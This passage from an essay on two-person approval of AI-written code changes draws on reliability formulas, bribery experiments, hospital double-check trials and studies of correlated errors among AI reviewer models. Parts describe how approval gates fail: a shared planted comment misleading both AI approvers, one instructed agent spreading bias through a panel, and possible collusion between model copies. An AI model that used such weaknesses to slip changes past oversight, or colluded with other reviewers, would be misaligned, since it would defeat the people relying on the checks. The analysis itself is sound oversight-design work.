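The last column follows from the joint-miss formula. If both approvers have the same miss rate *p*, the probability that one misses a defect the other has missed is *p* + *ρ*(1 − *p*), so each level of dependence corresponds to one value of *ρ*. The level names sound stronger than the values they stand for, since "moderate" dependence removes only a seventh of the second approval's benefit. The railway students, who worked alone, had a correlation between the values for moderate and high dependence.

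Swain and Guttmann call zero dependence between a worker and a checker "most unusual". They say dependence rises when the two people have similar training, status and responsibilities, or when the tasks are close together in time and place. They advise analysts to choose the higher level of dependence when in doubt. They also acknowledge that much of the handbook's quantification is their own judgment, so estimates made with the scale are systematic guesses.

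One of their examples is a tax return. Someone who adds a column of figures twice from top to bottom will probably repeat a mistake, so dependence is high. Adding from bottom to top the second time lowers it, but a badly written 3 may still look like an 8. Waiting a day makes the second check of the arithmetic nearly independent but does little to correct a misreading of an ambiguous instruction. If a customer gives a tax firm false but believable expense records, the firm depends completely on the customer, however good its accountants are. Two engineers working from the refund specification are in the same position as the accountants. Their dependence might be moderate or high for most coding errors, but it is complete for the wrong limit.

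A shared tool can have the same effect. In another example, a technician calibrates three instruments with the same test equipment. If each calibration had a 1% chance of being wrong and the errors were independent, all three would be wrong one time in a million. But the technician may set up the test equipment wrongly, which would affect every calibration. Swain and Guttmann put the chance of this at 1%, and they give a 10% chance that the technician won't become suspicious when the second instrument also seems to need adjusting. Multiplying the two gives a one in a thousand chance that all three are wrong. Two approvers who rely on the same faulty test suite run a similar risk.

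Later guidance for the US nuclear regulator, *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011), attributes dependence more specifically to a shared mistaken picture of the situation, which any sufficiently clear new information can correct. For people who check an action over the operator's shoulder, the method assumes at least moderate dependence for a second checker and at least high dependence for a third, unless the analyst can justify less. It treats dependence between larger, separate events as the exception. *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis* (Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh, 2026) still describes dependency among human actions as a critical source of uncertainty.

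### The price in sound changes

If each approver falsely rejects 10% of sound changes and the two do so independently, both accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, and the gate blocks the other 19%. Correlation between their errors lowers that share because the approvers more often reject the same sound changes. At *ρ* = 0.5, the gate blocks 14.5%.

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared this rule with its opposite. In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization (1985)*, a hierarchy undertakes a project only if two levels approve it, which happens with probability *p*² if each approves with probability *p*. In what they call a polyarchy, either of two parties can go ahead alone, so the probability is *p*(2 − *p*). For independent approvers with the error rates used here, the results are:

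| | Both must accept | Either may accept |
|---|---|---|
| Defective changes released | 4% | 36% |
| Sound changes stopped | 19% | 1% |

Neither rule is better in general, because the choice depends on how many projects are bad and how much harm each kind of error does. Sah and Stiglitz (1984), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, judged the conditions that favor polyarchy to be more plausible. They were thinking of economic projects, where a rejected idea may be a real loss. An engineer can usually fix and resubmit a rejected software change, so a false rejection causes some rework and delay but doesn't lose the whole value of the change. A harmful release can do a lot of damage. Both differences favor requiring two approvals for risky code, though not necessarily for low-risk changes such as edits to help pages.

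### Less effort and larger panels

All of this assumes that approvers work just as hard when there are two of them. If both relax because they expect the other to catch mistakes, the benefit can disappear. Two independent approvers who each miss 45% of defects jointly miss 0.45², or about 20%, which is no better than one careful approver who misses 20%. When approvers' errors are correlated at *ρ* = 0.5, the benefit is gone once each misses about 31%.

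It is tempting to respond by adding approvers. For a panel whose votes all have the same variance and the same pairwise correlation *ρ*, the variance of the average vote is (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n* times that of a single vote. Among *n* independent votes it would be 1/*n*. The panel's effective number of votes is therefore:

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

At *ρ* = 0.5, two approvers count as 1.33 independent votes, nine count as 1.8, and no panel, however large, reaches 2. The formula measures the precision of an average, not the chance that every member misses a defect, which depends on more than the correlation between pairs. Eckhardt and Lee made a related objection to models with a single correlation coefficient, because the chance of failing together probably varies from input to input.

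The effect of adding reviewers also depends on the voting rule. Eckhardt and Lee showed that adding versions makes a majority vote less reliable on inputs that most versions get wrong. If 60% of reviewers would miss a certain defect and reviewers work independently, a majority of three misses it 65% of the time and a majority of five 68%. Requiring all five to accept lets the defect through only 8% of the time, but if each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of sound changes, this rule blocks 41% of them. Sah and Stiglitz describe the same trade-off in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), where requiring a larger consensus reduces approvals of both bad and good projects.

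### When someone wants the approvals to fail

For misuse, the relevant probability is that an attacker obtains both approvals. Suppose the chance of compromising either approver separately is 5%. If the attacker has to do this twice, by unrelated means, the chance is 0.25%. If both approvals come from one account, it goes back to 5%, because a single theft yields both. More generally, let *s* be the chance that the attacker gains control of something both approvers depend on, and let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be the chances of compromising each of them in other ways:

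P(both compromised) = *s* + (1 − *s*)*c*₁*c*₂

Even a fairly secure shared component can account for most of the risk. If an attacker has a 2% chance of taking over the administrator account that controls both approvers, the total risk is about 2.2%, nine times the figure for separate approvers. To reduce it, the team has to protect or split that account, since making either approver more secure would hardly change the total.

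A model or input that both approvers share also counts toward *s*, since one misleading text may get both approvals. The attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.25% chance of success, the chance that at least one of twenty independent attempts succeeds is about 5%.

The average miss rate understates the risk from an attacker, who doesn't choose defects at random. In the earlier example of easy and hard defects, 13% of defects got past both approvers, but an attacker who always planted a hard one would succeed 64% of the time. In the railway data, an attacker who chose the best fault for each pairing would get past two testers 89% of the time, two code readers 66% of the time, and one of each only 41% of the time. Combining different methods therefore helps more against deliberate flaws than the averages suggest, although an attacker who can test flaws against both methods may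 find one that works better than any of these sixteen faults.

### A cost calculation

Suppose 2% of the specifications that agents write are harmful, and each harmful one that reaches production costs 50,000 dollars. With no approver, the expected harm is 1,000 dollars per specification. One approver who misses 20% of the harmful specifications reduces it to 200 dollars. If a second approver has the same miss rate and the misses are independent, the expected harm falls to 40 dollars, which saves another 160 dollars. If the misses are correlated at *ρ* = 0.5, the expected harm falls only to 120 dollars, and the second approver saves 80 dollars.

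We can weigh this against the costs using illustrative figures. The second approver spends half an hour on each specification at 100 dollars an hour, and waiting for the second approval costs another 20 dollars. Each approver rejects 10% of sound specifications, with the same correlation as for misses, and each sound specification that the gate stops costs 400 dollars in rework and delay.

| Dollars per specification | *ρ* = 0 | *ρ* = 0.5 |
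|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided by the second approver | 160 | 80 |
| Second approver's time | −50 | −50 |
| Waiting | −20 | −20 |
| Additional false rejections | −35 | −18 |
| Net | 55 | −8 |

Under these assumptions, the second approval saves more than it costs only if the approvers are independent enough. Replacing a second engineer with someone whose misses are unrelated to the first engineer's would be worth about 62 dollars per specification, so a retailer could afford to pay the finance manager considerably more than 50 dollars to read the refund rules. The loss at *ρ* = 0.5 also shrinks to roughly nothing if the second approver reads only the specifications that the first has accepted, about 89% of the total.

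Whether a second approval is worthwhile depends heavily on the risk. If only 1% of specifications are harmful, the savings fall to 80 and 40 dollars, and the second approval loses money in both cases. If harm costs 500,000 dollars instead of 50,000, the second approval is clearly worthwhile in both. This supports requiring one for changes to payments or access rights, but not for every change.

The same figures give a threshold for Sah and Stiglitz's comparison. With independent approvers, letting either one accept would add 320 dollars in expected harm per specification compared with requiring both, but would prevent the false rejection of about 18% of specifications. Letting either one accept is therefore worthwhile only if a false rejection costs more than about 1,800 dollars.

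### The numbers a team rarely has

A team usually knows what an hour of review costs and can measure how long changes wait. Miss rates are harder to measure because unnoticed defects go unrecorded. The share of harmful specifications is hard to measure for the same reason, and a single very expensive failure can dominate the average cost of harm. The correlation between the approvers' errors is probably the least known, since estimating it requires both approvers' verdicts on the same defects. If the second approver sees only what the first has accepted, there is no second verdict on the defects the first one caught.

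The rate at which two approvers agree does not show how well they detect defects. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of two automated graders that pass everything, so they agree 100% of the time and detect nothing. Detection is also hard to measure from a proportional sample when most changes are sound, because the sample contains few defects. In another of Jarmak's examples, 1,000 items include 20 defects, so a proportional sample of 100 contains only two, and missing one of them changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

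At a 2% rate of harmful specifications, a team would have to examine about 5,000 to find 100 harmful ones. Even then, a measured joint miss rate of 12% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. Sorting defects into broad types doesn't solve the problem, because the average for each type hides its hardest faults. When Littlewood and colleagues grouped the railway faults into two classes and used only the class averages, the predicted joint miss rate for two code readers dropped from 24.4% to 20.7%. They also distinguish between finding many faults and making a program more reliable, since some faults cause far more failures than others. A team would therefore need to weight each miss in the cost calculation by the harm it could do. Planting known defects is quicker than waiting for real ones, but the accuracy of the estimate then depends on how closely the planted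 defects match real ones in difficulty and harm.

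## What studies of human double-checking found

Researchers have tested human checkers by planting errors for them to find and by offering them bribes. A second person usually catches some errors that the first missed, but often fewer than they would if the two people's misses were independent. It is less clear whether a second person also prevents dishonesty, because in one experiment pairs of officials did more corrupt favors than officials who decided alone.

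### Bribes offered to one official or two

*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested the four-eyes rule on 192 people in Munich. In each round, a player acting as a firm could offer an official up to 12 units of money, and the experimenter tripled the offer. An official who rejected it kept only the original amount, and the rest went to the public. An official who accepted kept the tripled sum and then chose whether to do the firm a favor, which earned the firm 16 units but cost the official 4 and the public 24. The public consisted of other participants or, in some sessions, a medical charity. The same players played together for ten rounds. A purely selfish official would accept the money and do no favor, so a purely selfish firm would never offer any.

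In half the sessions, two officials decided together. They first voted separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's vote and voted again, and if they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they never agreed, the honest choice won, so either official could block a corrupt deal.

| | Average bribe | Corrupt deals completed | Completed deals that both officials favored from the start |
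|---|---|---|---|
| One official | 3.2 | 25% | – |
| Two officials, each paid the full tripled bribe | 3.6 | 47% | 24% |
| Two officials who split the tripled bribe | 4.2 | 42% | 22% |

If each member of a pair had behaved like a lone official, and independently of the other, only about 6% of deals would have gone through. Even if the two had always thought alike, the rate would have been 25%, the same as for lone officials. The actual rate was 47%, so deciding together must have changed what the officials did.

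The officials' first votes help explain how. When each official received the full bribe, the two initially disagreed on 32% of deals, and the objector gave way in 73% of those cases despite having a veto. When they split the bribe, the objector gave way 53% of the time. If the first votes had been final and the officials had still voted the same way, pairs would have completed roughly as many corrupt deals as lone officials. That is far more than 6%, probably in part because both officials were looking at the same bribe.

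Schikora also read the messages and found that, of 132 statements, 56% supported a strategy that would keep the bribes coming and only 12% mentioned the harm to others. Pairs were also more selective about the size of a bribe than individuals were. Schikora estimated that a bribe of 2 units succeeded 15% of the time with a lone official and 9% with a pair that received full payment, while a bribe of 8 units succeeded 56% of the time with a lone official and 72% with such a pair. Some officials suggested refusing a small bribe so that the firm would offer more in the next round.

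The experiment had only 28 pairs of officials, who played for small sums with no risk of dismissal or prosecution. Both officials in each pair also profited from the bribe. An approver who gains nothing from a bad change has less reason to approve it. This is a good argument for BaFin's practice of having the second vote on a loan come from an office that does not bring in business.

It isn't clear how much the conversation mattered. *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018) reports a student experiment that compared pairs of bribe-takers who could communicate with pairs who could not. It found that communication had no significant effect on the bribe-takers. In Schikora's design, officials who disagreed learned each other's vote before they could write to each other, and learning the vote may have been enough to persuade some of them.

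*Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) applied the two-person rule to the bribers, so that two people decided together on the bribe to offer. This made no difference in a single encounter but reduced bribes when the players met repeatedly. Together, the two main experiments suggest that a pair takes more bribes when both members profit and can build a lasting relationship with the briber, while pairing the people who pay can reduce bribery. Neither experiment tested an approver with no stake in the deal, which is the arrangement most separation-of-duties rules aim for.

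### Medication checks in hospitals

There is much more evidence on honest mistakes, most of it from hospitals, where two nurses often have to check a drug before a patient receives it. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses treated a simulated patient. The researchers randomly assigned each pair to a drug that required either one check or two, and planted a wrong dose and a wrong vial. Two of the 22 pairs in the single-check group caught the wrong dose, compared with seven of the 21 in the double-check group. The wrong vial was easier to spot, and 54% of the single-check group noticed it, as did all of the double-check group.

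The second check seems to have helped, although two-thirds of the pairs who used it still missed the wrong dose. The sample is small, so the difference in dose errors could be due to chance. The two groups also handled different drugs. The double-check group had insulin, which nurses may treat with more care regardless of the rule.

Observations on real wards gave a different result. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) describes a study in which observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of those doses. The nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses when they double-checked and 71 per 100 when they skipped the check or left it incomplete. The rates are high partly because the researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital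 policy as an error, except for early or late doses.

The clash is probably mainly because the nurses on the wards seldom followed the policy. Only 36 of the 3,563 doses (1%) received an independent check. For another 3,296, one nurse told the other something about what to expect, such as the name of the drug. A nurse who has been told what to expect tends to look for confirmation, and may read the label as the colleague described it. The study therefore shows little benefit from a second nurse who already knows the first one's answer. It included too few independent checks to analyze their effect.

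The studies also measured different outcomes. Douglass and colleagues counted how many planted errors nurses caught, whereas the ward observers counted errors in the doses that patients received. The ward doses that went without a full check were not chosen at random. There were only 231 of them, so the estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with anything from a reduction of about a third in the odds of an error to an increase of about a fifth.

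Optional checks looked more useful. For drugs that did not require a second nurse, there were 29 errors per 100 doses when nurses asked for a check anyway and 37 when they did not. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and circumstances, the odds of an error were 29% lower with a check. Nurses with less than two years of experience asked for checks more often, so a check may work better when somebody has a doubt. But the nurses chose which doses to check, and those doses may have differed in ways that the adjustment missed.

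Koyama, Maddox and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020) and found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors or harm. They rated only three of the studies as good, and few of the 13 had measured whether the checks were independent. In one hospital trial, the double-check group reported its own errors anonymously, while researchers searched the medical records of the other group. That difference would make double-checking look better than it was. A trial on three geriatric wards, with about 129,000 doses, found 2.1 errors per 1,000 doses with two nurses and 3.0 with one. But it relied partly on voluntary reports, and the error rate fell on every ward during the trial.

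PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* objected that both good studies of effectiveness, an observational study in Finland and the simulation by Douglass and colleagues, favored double-checking. Koyama and colleagues had counted the simulation as showing no significant association. The disagreement is mostly about how to treat a large difference in a very small sample. PSQH is right that the result points toward a benefit, but 43 pairs of nurses are too few to establish one.

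### What happened when the checks were independent

*Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomized trial in which nurses did make their checks separately. Working in pairs, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals took part in 41 two-hour simulations with planted errors. Each pair used both methods, in random order. Nurses caught 66.3% of the errors with a single check and 77.7% with an independent double check.

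The table converts these results into miss rates and adds a rough calculation of what two equally good, independent nurses would miss.

| Nurses | One nurse missed | Two would miss, if independent | Two nurses missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 33.7% | 11.4% | 22.3% |
| Five or more years of experience | 36.8% | 13.5% | 17.5% |
| Less than five years | 27.0% | 7.3% | 33.0% |

Adding a second nurse brought about half the benefit expected if the two nurses' errors were independent. A correlation of 0.5 between two approvers would produce the same shortfall, but here it combines two effects, since nurses may have overlooked the same errors and may also have tried less hard. Experienced nurses got most of the predicted benefit. Among less experienced nurses, double-checking seems to have been slightly worse than single-checking, though that difference could easily be chance.

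The trial produced some direct evidence of reduced effort. Early-career nurses caught 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers, perhaps because they expected the second nurse to find what they missed. Keeping the checks separate did not prevent this, since a nurse can work without seeing a colleague's answer and still rely on that colleague to catch errors.

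In her 2026 article, Westbrook argues for an end to mandatory double-checking and writes that nurses in pairs were 10% less likely to detect planted errors than nurses working alone. This figure presumably refers to individual performance within a pair, because the two nurses together caught more errors. Her argument about practicality is stronger. A second check takes six to nine minutes, and nurses told the researchers that truly independent checks were not feasible on a busy ward. A rule that works in a simulation may bring little benefit in practice if staff cannot follow it.

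One pediatric intensive care unit stopped requiring the second check. *Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit* (Konwinski, Steenland and colleagues, 2024) found that double-checking had no effect on reported medication events compared with single checks. The study covered more than 4,000 children over 40 months, and Westbrook notes that deaths and lengths of stay did not increase either. But reported events are a weak measure because staff can report only the errors they notice. Even a study of this size might miss very rare and serious errors.

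Hospital records wouldn't have revealed the problem in Sydney, because two signatures look the same whether the second nurse calculated the dose or agreed with a colleague. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, cautions that a documented check is not necessarily an independent one.

### Relying on the other person

People tend to feel less obliged to act when others could act instead, which social psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In John Darley and Bibb Latané's 1968 experiment, participants heard over an intercom what seemed to be another person having a seizure. Before the seizure ended, 85% of those who believed nobody else could hear it sought help, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening. Social loafing is a related tendency to put less effort into shared work. ECRI's *Independent Double Checks*, which supports selective use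 of the practice, reports that many health workers see sharing responsibility as the main purpose of double-checking. That attitude could lead them to check less carefully, making the second check less useful.

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reviews several cases in which people made less effort when they shared the task of checking. In two aviation studies, two-person crews noticed no more autopilot failures than individuals did. In a simulated chemical plant, two people working at the same time did no more cross-checking in total than one person working alone. In another study, people looked for errors in a document that a colleague had already reviewed. They spent less time and missed more errors when the colleague was highly reliable.

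Cymek's own experiments show that this doesn't always happen. Participants searched 320 mammogram-like images for a few letters hidden in visual noise. Some worked alone, while others believed they were the first or second member of a team. Their computers were not connected, and Cymek combined their results afterwards. Neither team member could see what the other had found.

People who worked alone found 40% of the letters, and the teams found 71%. Two independent people with the solo miss rate would have found about 64%. Team members did slightly better individually than people who worked alone, though this may have been chance. At the team members' own miss rates, the teams would have found 73% if the misses were independent, so the misses overlapped only slightly more than expected by chance. One possible reason is that the letters were in random places, so a miss depended largely on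 where a person looked. Code reviewers who share a mistaken idea of what a program should do are more likely to miss the same errors. The teams also raised about twice as many false alarms as people who worked alone, though still only three per 320 images.

In a second experiment, the second inspector saw marks that seemed to come from a very reliable partner. These inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for the first inspectors. In the last quarter of the task the marks stopped, as if the partner had become tired. The second inspectors then found 34% of the letters, about the same as people who worked alone (36%). In an earlier study by the same researcher, second checkers put in much less effort when they saw the first checker's results and had other tasks to do at the same time. An engineer who approves changes between meetings is probably closer to that situation.

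Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons, asked in a 2004 article, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, whether more guards make a nuclear facility more secure. He described three ways they might not. A new guard may be the insider who steals the material. Guards may also shirk because they expect others to be watching. And managers who believe the extra guards have made the facility safer may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

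The first danger depends on what the new person can do alone. If each guard has a 1% chance of being a thief and any one of them can open the vault, ten guards bring the chance of at least one thief to almost 10%. A second approver is different, because neither approver can release a change alone. But if the role also gives that person the power to bypass the gate or read production passwords, Sagan's objection applies in full. The other two dangers don't require anyone to be dishonest. An engineering team might accept larger or more hurried changes because two people will look at them, and could lose much of the protection as a result. Sagan identifies how redundancy can fail but does not measure how often it does.

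### More reviewers for the same code

Software researchers have also tested whether more reviewers catch more defects. Adam Porter and colleagues (1997) ran an experiment while professional developers were building a commercial product. They randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers to each inspection team, from a pool of 11 experienced developers, and had either one or two teams inspect the code. Neither choice significantly affected how well the inspections found defects, although some combinations made them take much longer. The evidence is unusually realistic because the code and deadlines were real. But it comes from one project, and differences between reviewers or pieces of code may have hidden a modest benefit from a second reader.

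Anne Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to examine a small web application with seven known security flaws. Nobody found all seven, and more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones. The number of reviewers needed depends on how hard the hardest flaw is to notice. If one reviewer in three notices a flaw, a team needs eight randomly chosen reviewers, working separately, for a 95% chance that at least one of them finds it. If only one in ten notices it, the team needs 29.

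Andrew Meneely and colleagues (2014) studied 159,254 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities discovered after release in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Files with more reviewers were more likely to contain a vulnerability, even after the researchers accounted for file size. Files were less likely to contain one if their reviewers had taken part in earlier reviews that fixed vulnerabilities.

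Complicated or exposed code probably attracts more reviewers and also contains more flaws, so the correlation doesn't show that extra reviewers cause vulnerabilities. Similarly, at the Sydney hospital, drugs that required a double check had twice as many errors per dose as other drugs because the policy singled out hazardous drugs. The finding about security experience could be confounded in the same way, but it fits the other evidence that what reviewers know matters more than how many there are.

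### Twenty-seven programs

In all of these studies, people could relax because they knew somebody else would check. Knight and Leveson largely removed that possibility in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They tested whether separately written versions of a program, the design Eckhardt and Lee had analyzed, fail independently.

Students wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program, based on a task from an aerospace company, had to read simulated radar data, evaluate a set of geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss their work and answered their questions by email to avoid giving hints in conversation. They had already corrected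 ambiguities in the specification that an earlier experiment had exposed.

Each student received 15 sample inputs with the correct answers. Each finished program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set would have filtered out the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson ran the accepted programs on a million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. A single wrong result counted as a failure.

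Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. Yet on some inputs, as many as eight programs failed together. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently at the 99% confidence level.

On average, a version failed on 0.07% of inputs. In a group of three, at least two failed together on 0.004% of inputs, compared with about 0.00015% if failures had been independent. Voting still reduced failures by a factor of roughly 18, but with independent failures the factor would have been almost 500.

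Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and several former students objected that Knight and Leveson had not tested it properly because they had used classroom programmers, a casual process and too little testing. The critics maintained that a disciplined process could preserve independence. In their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, six teams produced 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical.

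In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed far less often than those in an earlier Los Angeles experiment, where the average failure rate was 27%, although they conceded that the inputs there may have been unusually difficult. They said that the 200 tests were only an entry requirement and that the students had already tested their own work. They added that the critics had not published failure rates for their newer experiment or tested whether its failures were independent. They also cited a NASA study of 20 programs, in which one of the critics, John Kelly, had taken part. It used a development method much closer to the critics' own and also found that the programs did not fail independently.

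The reply's more important point is that two programs can fail on the same input without containing the same fault. Knight and Leveson found coincident failures caused by faults in seemingly unrelated parts of the programs, which Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) examined in detail in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*. Counting identical faults, as the critics did, can therefore make a set of programs look much more independent than it is. Similarly, the refund error may reach production because one approver never looked at the limit and the other misunderstood it.

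Critics rightly noted that one student project cannot establish how every group of programmers will fail. Knight and Leveson agreed, and claimed only that failures were not independent for the problem they studied. Their result is still enough that anyone who multiplies failure rates should have to show that the failures are independent. This is hard to show for systems that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such levels of reliability.

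For decades, N-version programming was mostly limited to safety-critical industries because writing a program several times was expensive. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are trying it again now that language models have made extra versions cheap. The lower cost does not make the versions fail independently.

### What may carry over to AI approvers

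Knight and Leveson's finding is the most likely to transfer to AI systems because it depends only on some cases being harder than others for everyone, not on laziness, loyalty or conversation. Their experiment was also more favorable than the refund example in one respect, because they had already corrected the specification, which is the shared cause of error in that example.

An AI approver that sees the first approver's verdict, or the author's explanation of why a change is safe, is in much the same position as a nurse in the ward observations who has just heard the name of the drug. Experiments on models are needed to show whether they respond to this as people do. Keeping approvers independent is much easier in software than on a busy ward, where it is hard to stop two nurses from talking. A gate can give each approver only the change and its evidence, and record both verdicts before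 revealing either.

The same arrangement would help against the pressure in Schikora's experiment, where many objectors gave in after learning how their partner had voted. A gate could treat the first rejection as final unless the author changes the code or someone outside the pair overrules it. This would cause some delay when the rejection was wrong. It also wouldn't help if both approvers wanted the bad change from the start, as both officials did in nearly a quarter of the deals.

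It is much harder to say whether AI approvers put in less effort when another approver is also checking. In people, this effect appears to depend on motivation, on whether anyone can identify their contribution and on what they believe about their partner. A model doesn't work shifts or have other patients waiting, so the human studies give no good estimate of how much less carefully it would work if told of a second approver. The studies are more relevant to a person who shares the job with a model, since that person can still get tired, defer to a reliable partner or assume that the partner has looked.

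Of these findings, the figures on time apply least to AI systems. Six minutes of a nurse's time is a lot when a hospital gives thousands of doses a day, but an AI approver may need only seconds, which would remove one of Westbrook's main objections to checking everything twice. The studies of code review give little reason to expect much from a third or fourth AI approver unless it can recognize something the others can't, though the speed of AI checks makes adding one tempting.

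## Experiments with AI reviewers that share a model

A second AI reviewer usually finds some errors that the first missed, even when both run on the same model. In the most direct experiment so far, a second reviewer running on a different model found more of these errors, but that model may just have been better at reviewing. Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes, so approval from a second company's model is weak evidence of an independent review.

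### What two reviewers can have in common

Suppose the online retailer has two AI approvers check the refund specification. If both run on the same model, they share the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds. Models from different companies have different weights, but they may have been trained on much of the same public text and code and learned the same errors from it.

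Two approvers can also make the same error for reasons that don't depend on the model. If both can read the conversation in which the agent wrote the specification, both will see its reasons for writing "per request". Shared instructions can limit both to the same faulty evidence. And if a dishonest clerk adds a comment claiming that finance has approved a limit per request, both will receive it. Copies of a model might also collude, but shared errors are a problem even if they don't.

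A team can easily give each approver a new session and its own instructions, but the material under review is harder to separate because both approvers have to read it. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), a paper on AI models as judges of code, includes a test that a team could copy, in which two versions have identical code but only one comes with a long self-justifying note. If a reviewer prefers the version with the note, it is responding to the note, since the code is the same.

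One compromised reviewer can also influence the others. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) set up panels of AI agents that scored résumés and read each other's assessments. They instructed one agent to push its scores toward ethnic or gender stereotypes. The bias spread to the other agents and persisted after the instruction was removed. It also spread when the agents ran on different models. Keeping approvers from seeing each other's opinions would prevent this spread, though a hostile comment in the code could still mislead each of them directly.

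### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a second data set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

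Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers somewhat more often than others. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and other shared characteristics. Better models make fewer mistakes, but they may share a larger proportion of them. Choosing approvers from different companies may not prevent shared mistakes either. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public statement links the two.

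These figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't measure the joint miss rate, which is how often both are wrong. An approver also has only one way to miss a defect, which is to accept the change, so two approvers who miss the same defect always agree. Agreement on wrong answers suggests shared misconceptions, which make joint misses more likely, but a team can't use the 60% in the formula for two approvals.

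Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false claim, which is much closer to a joint false approval. They tested 15 models with downloadable weights on five sets of claims. Besides reading the models' answers, they used probes, which are simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true.

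With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of models mattered much more than whether they came from different families. A team would learn more by testing its two candidates on known defects than by checking who made them. However, the claims were short statements, and the same-family pairs were two different models rather than two copies of one. Moving from two copies to two different models may help more than changing families did here.

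Gorbett and his coauthors also devised a check that doesn't require knowing the right answers. They ask each model about a statement and its opposite, such as whether 61 is less than 72 and whether it is more. If two models accept both statements, they must share an error. The retailer could ask each approver, in separate sessions, whether the code limits a customer to 500 dollars a day and whether a customer can collect more than 500 dollars in a day. Two approvers that answer yes to both questions should not be approving refund code. The check misses consistent errors, such as when an approver wrongly answers yes to the first question and no to the second.

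### Adding more reviewers

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. An approver does something similar when it compares a specification with the original request.

The nine models counted as 2.18 independent votes under the effective-vote formula. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If the models had erred independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those. With independent errors, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

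Choosing models from different companies hardly helped. The three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from two companies, and keeping only the best model from each family lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93. Asking the models to reason step by step also made their errors more similar.

The sentence pairs were often ambiguous, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. This ambiguity explains only part of the result, because the models still counted as just 2.67 votes on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Differences in difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, accounted for only about 7% of the panel's shortfall. The models therefore seem to share weaknesses that people don't have, which is a reason to make one of the two approvers a person. Kohli cautions that errors could be either more or less correlated in code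 review than they were in this experiment.

A majority vote can also overrule a correct minority. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. Dual sign-off instead lets a single correct objection stop a change.

### A second copy or a second model

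In real review, a model has to notice errors without the list of possible answers that a multiple-choice question provides. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this on 30 pieces of work in Korean: ten Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. According to the run logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all of them and then planted five errors in each, 150 in total. Song ran 900 review sessions under ten conditions, some with Claude as the reviewer and the others with GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash.

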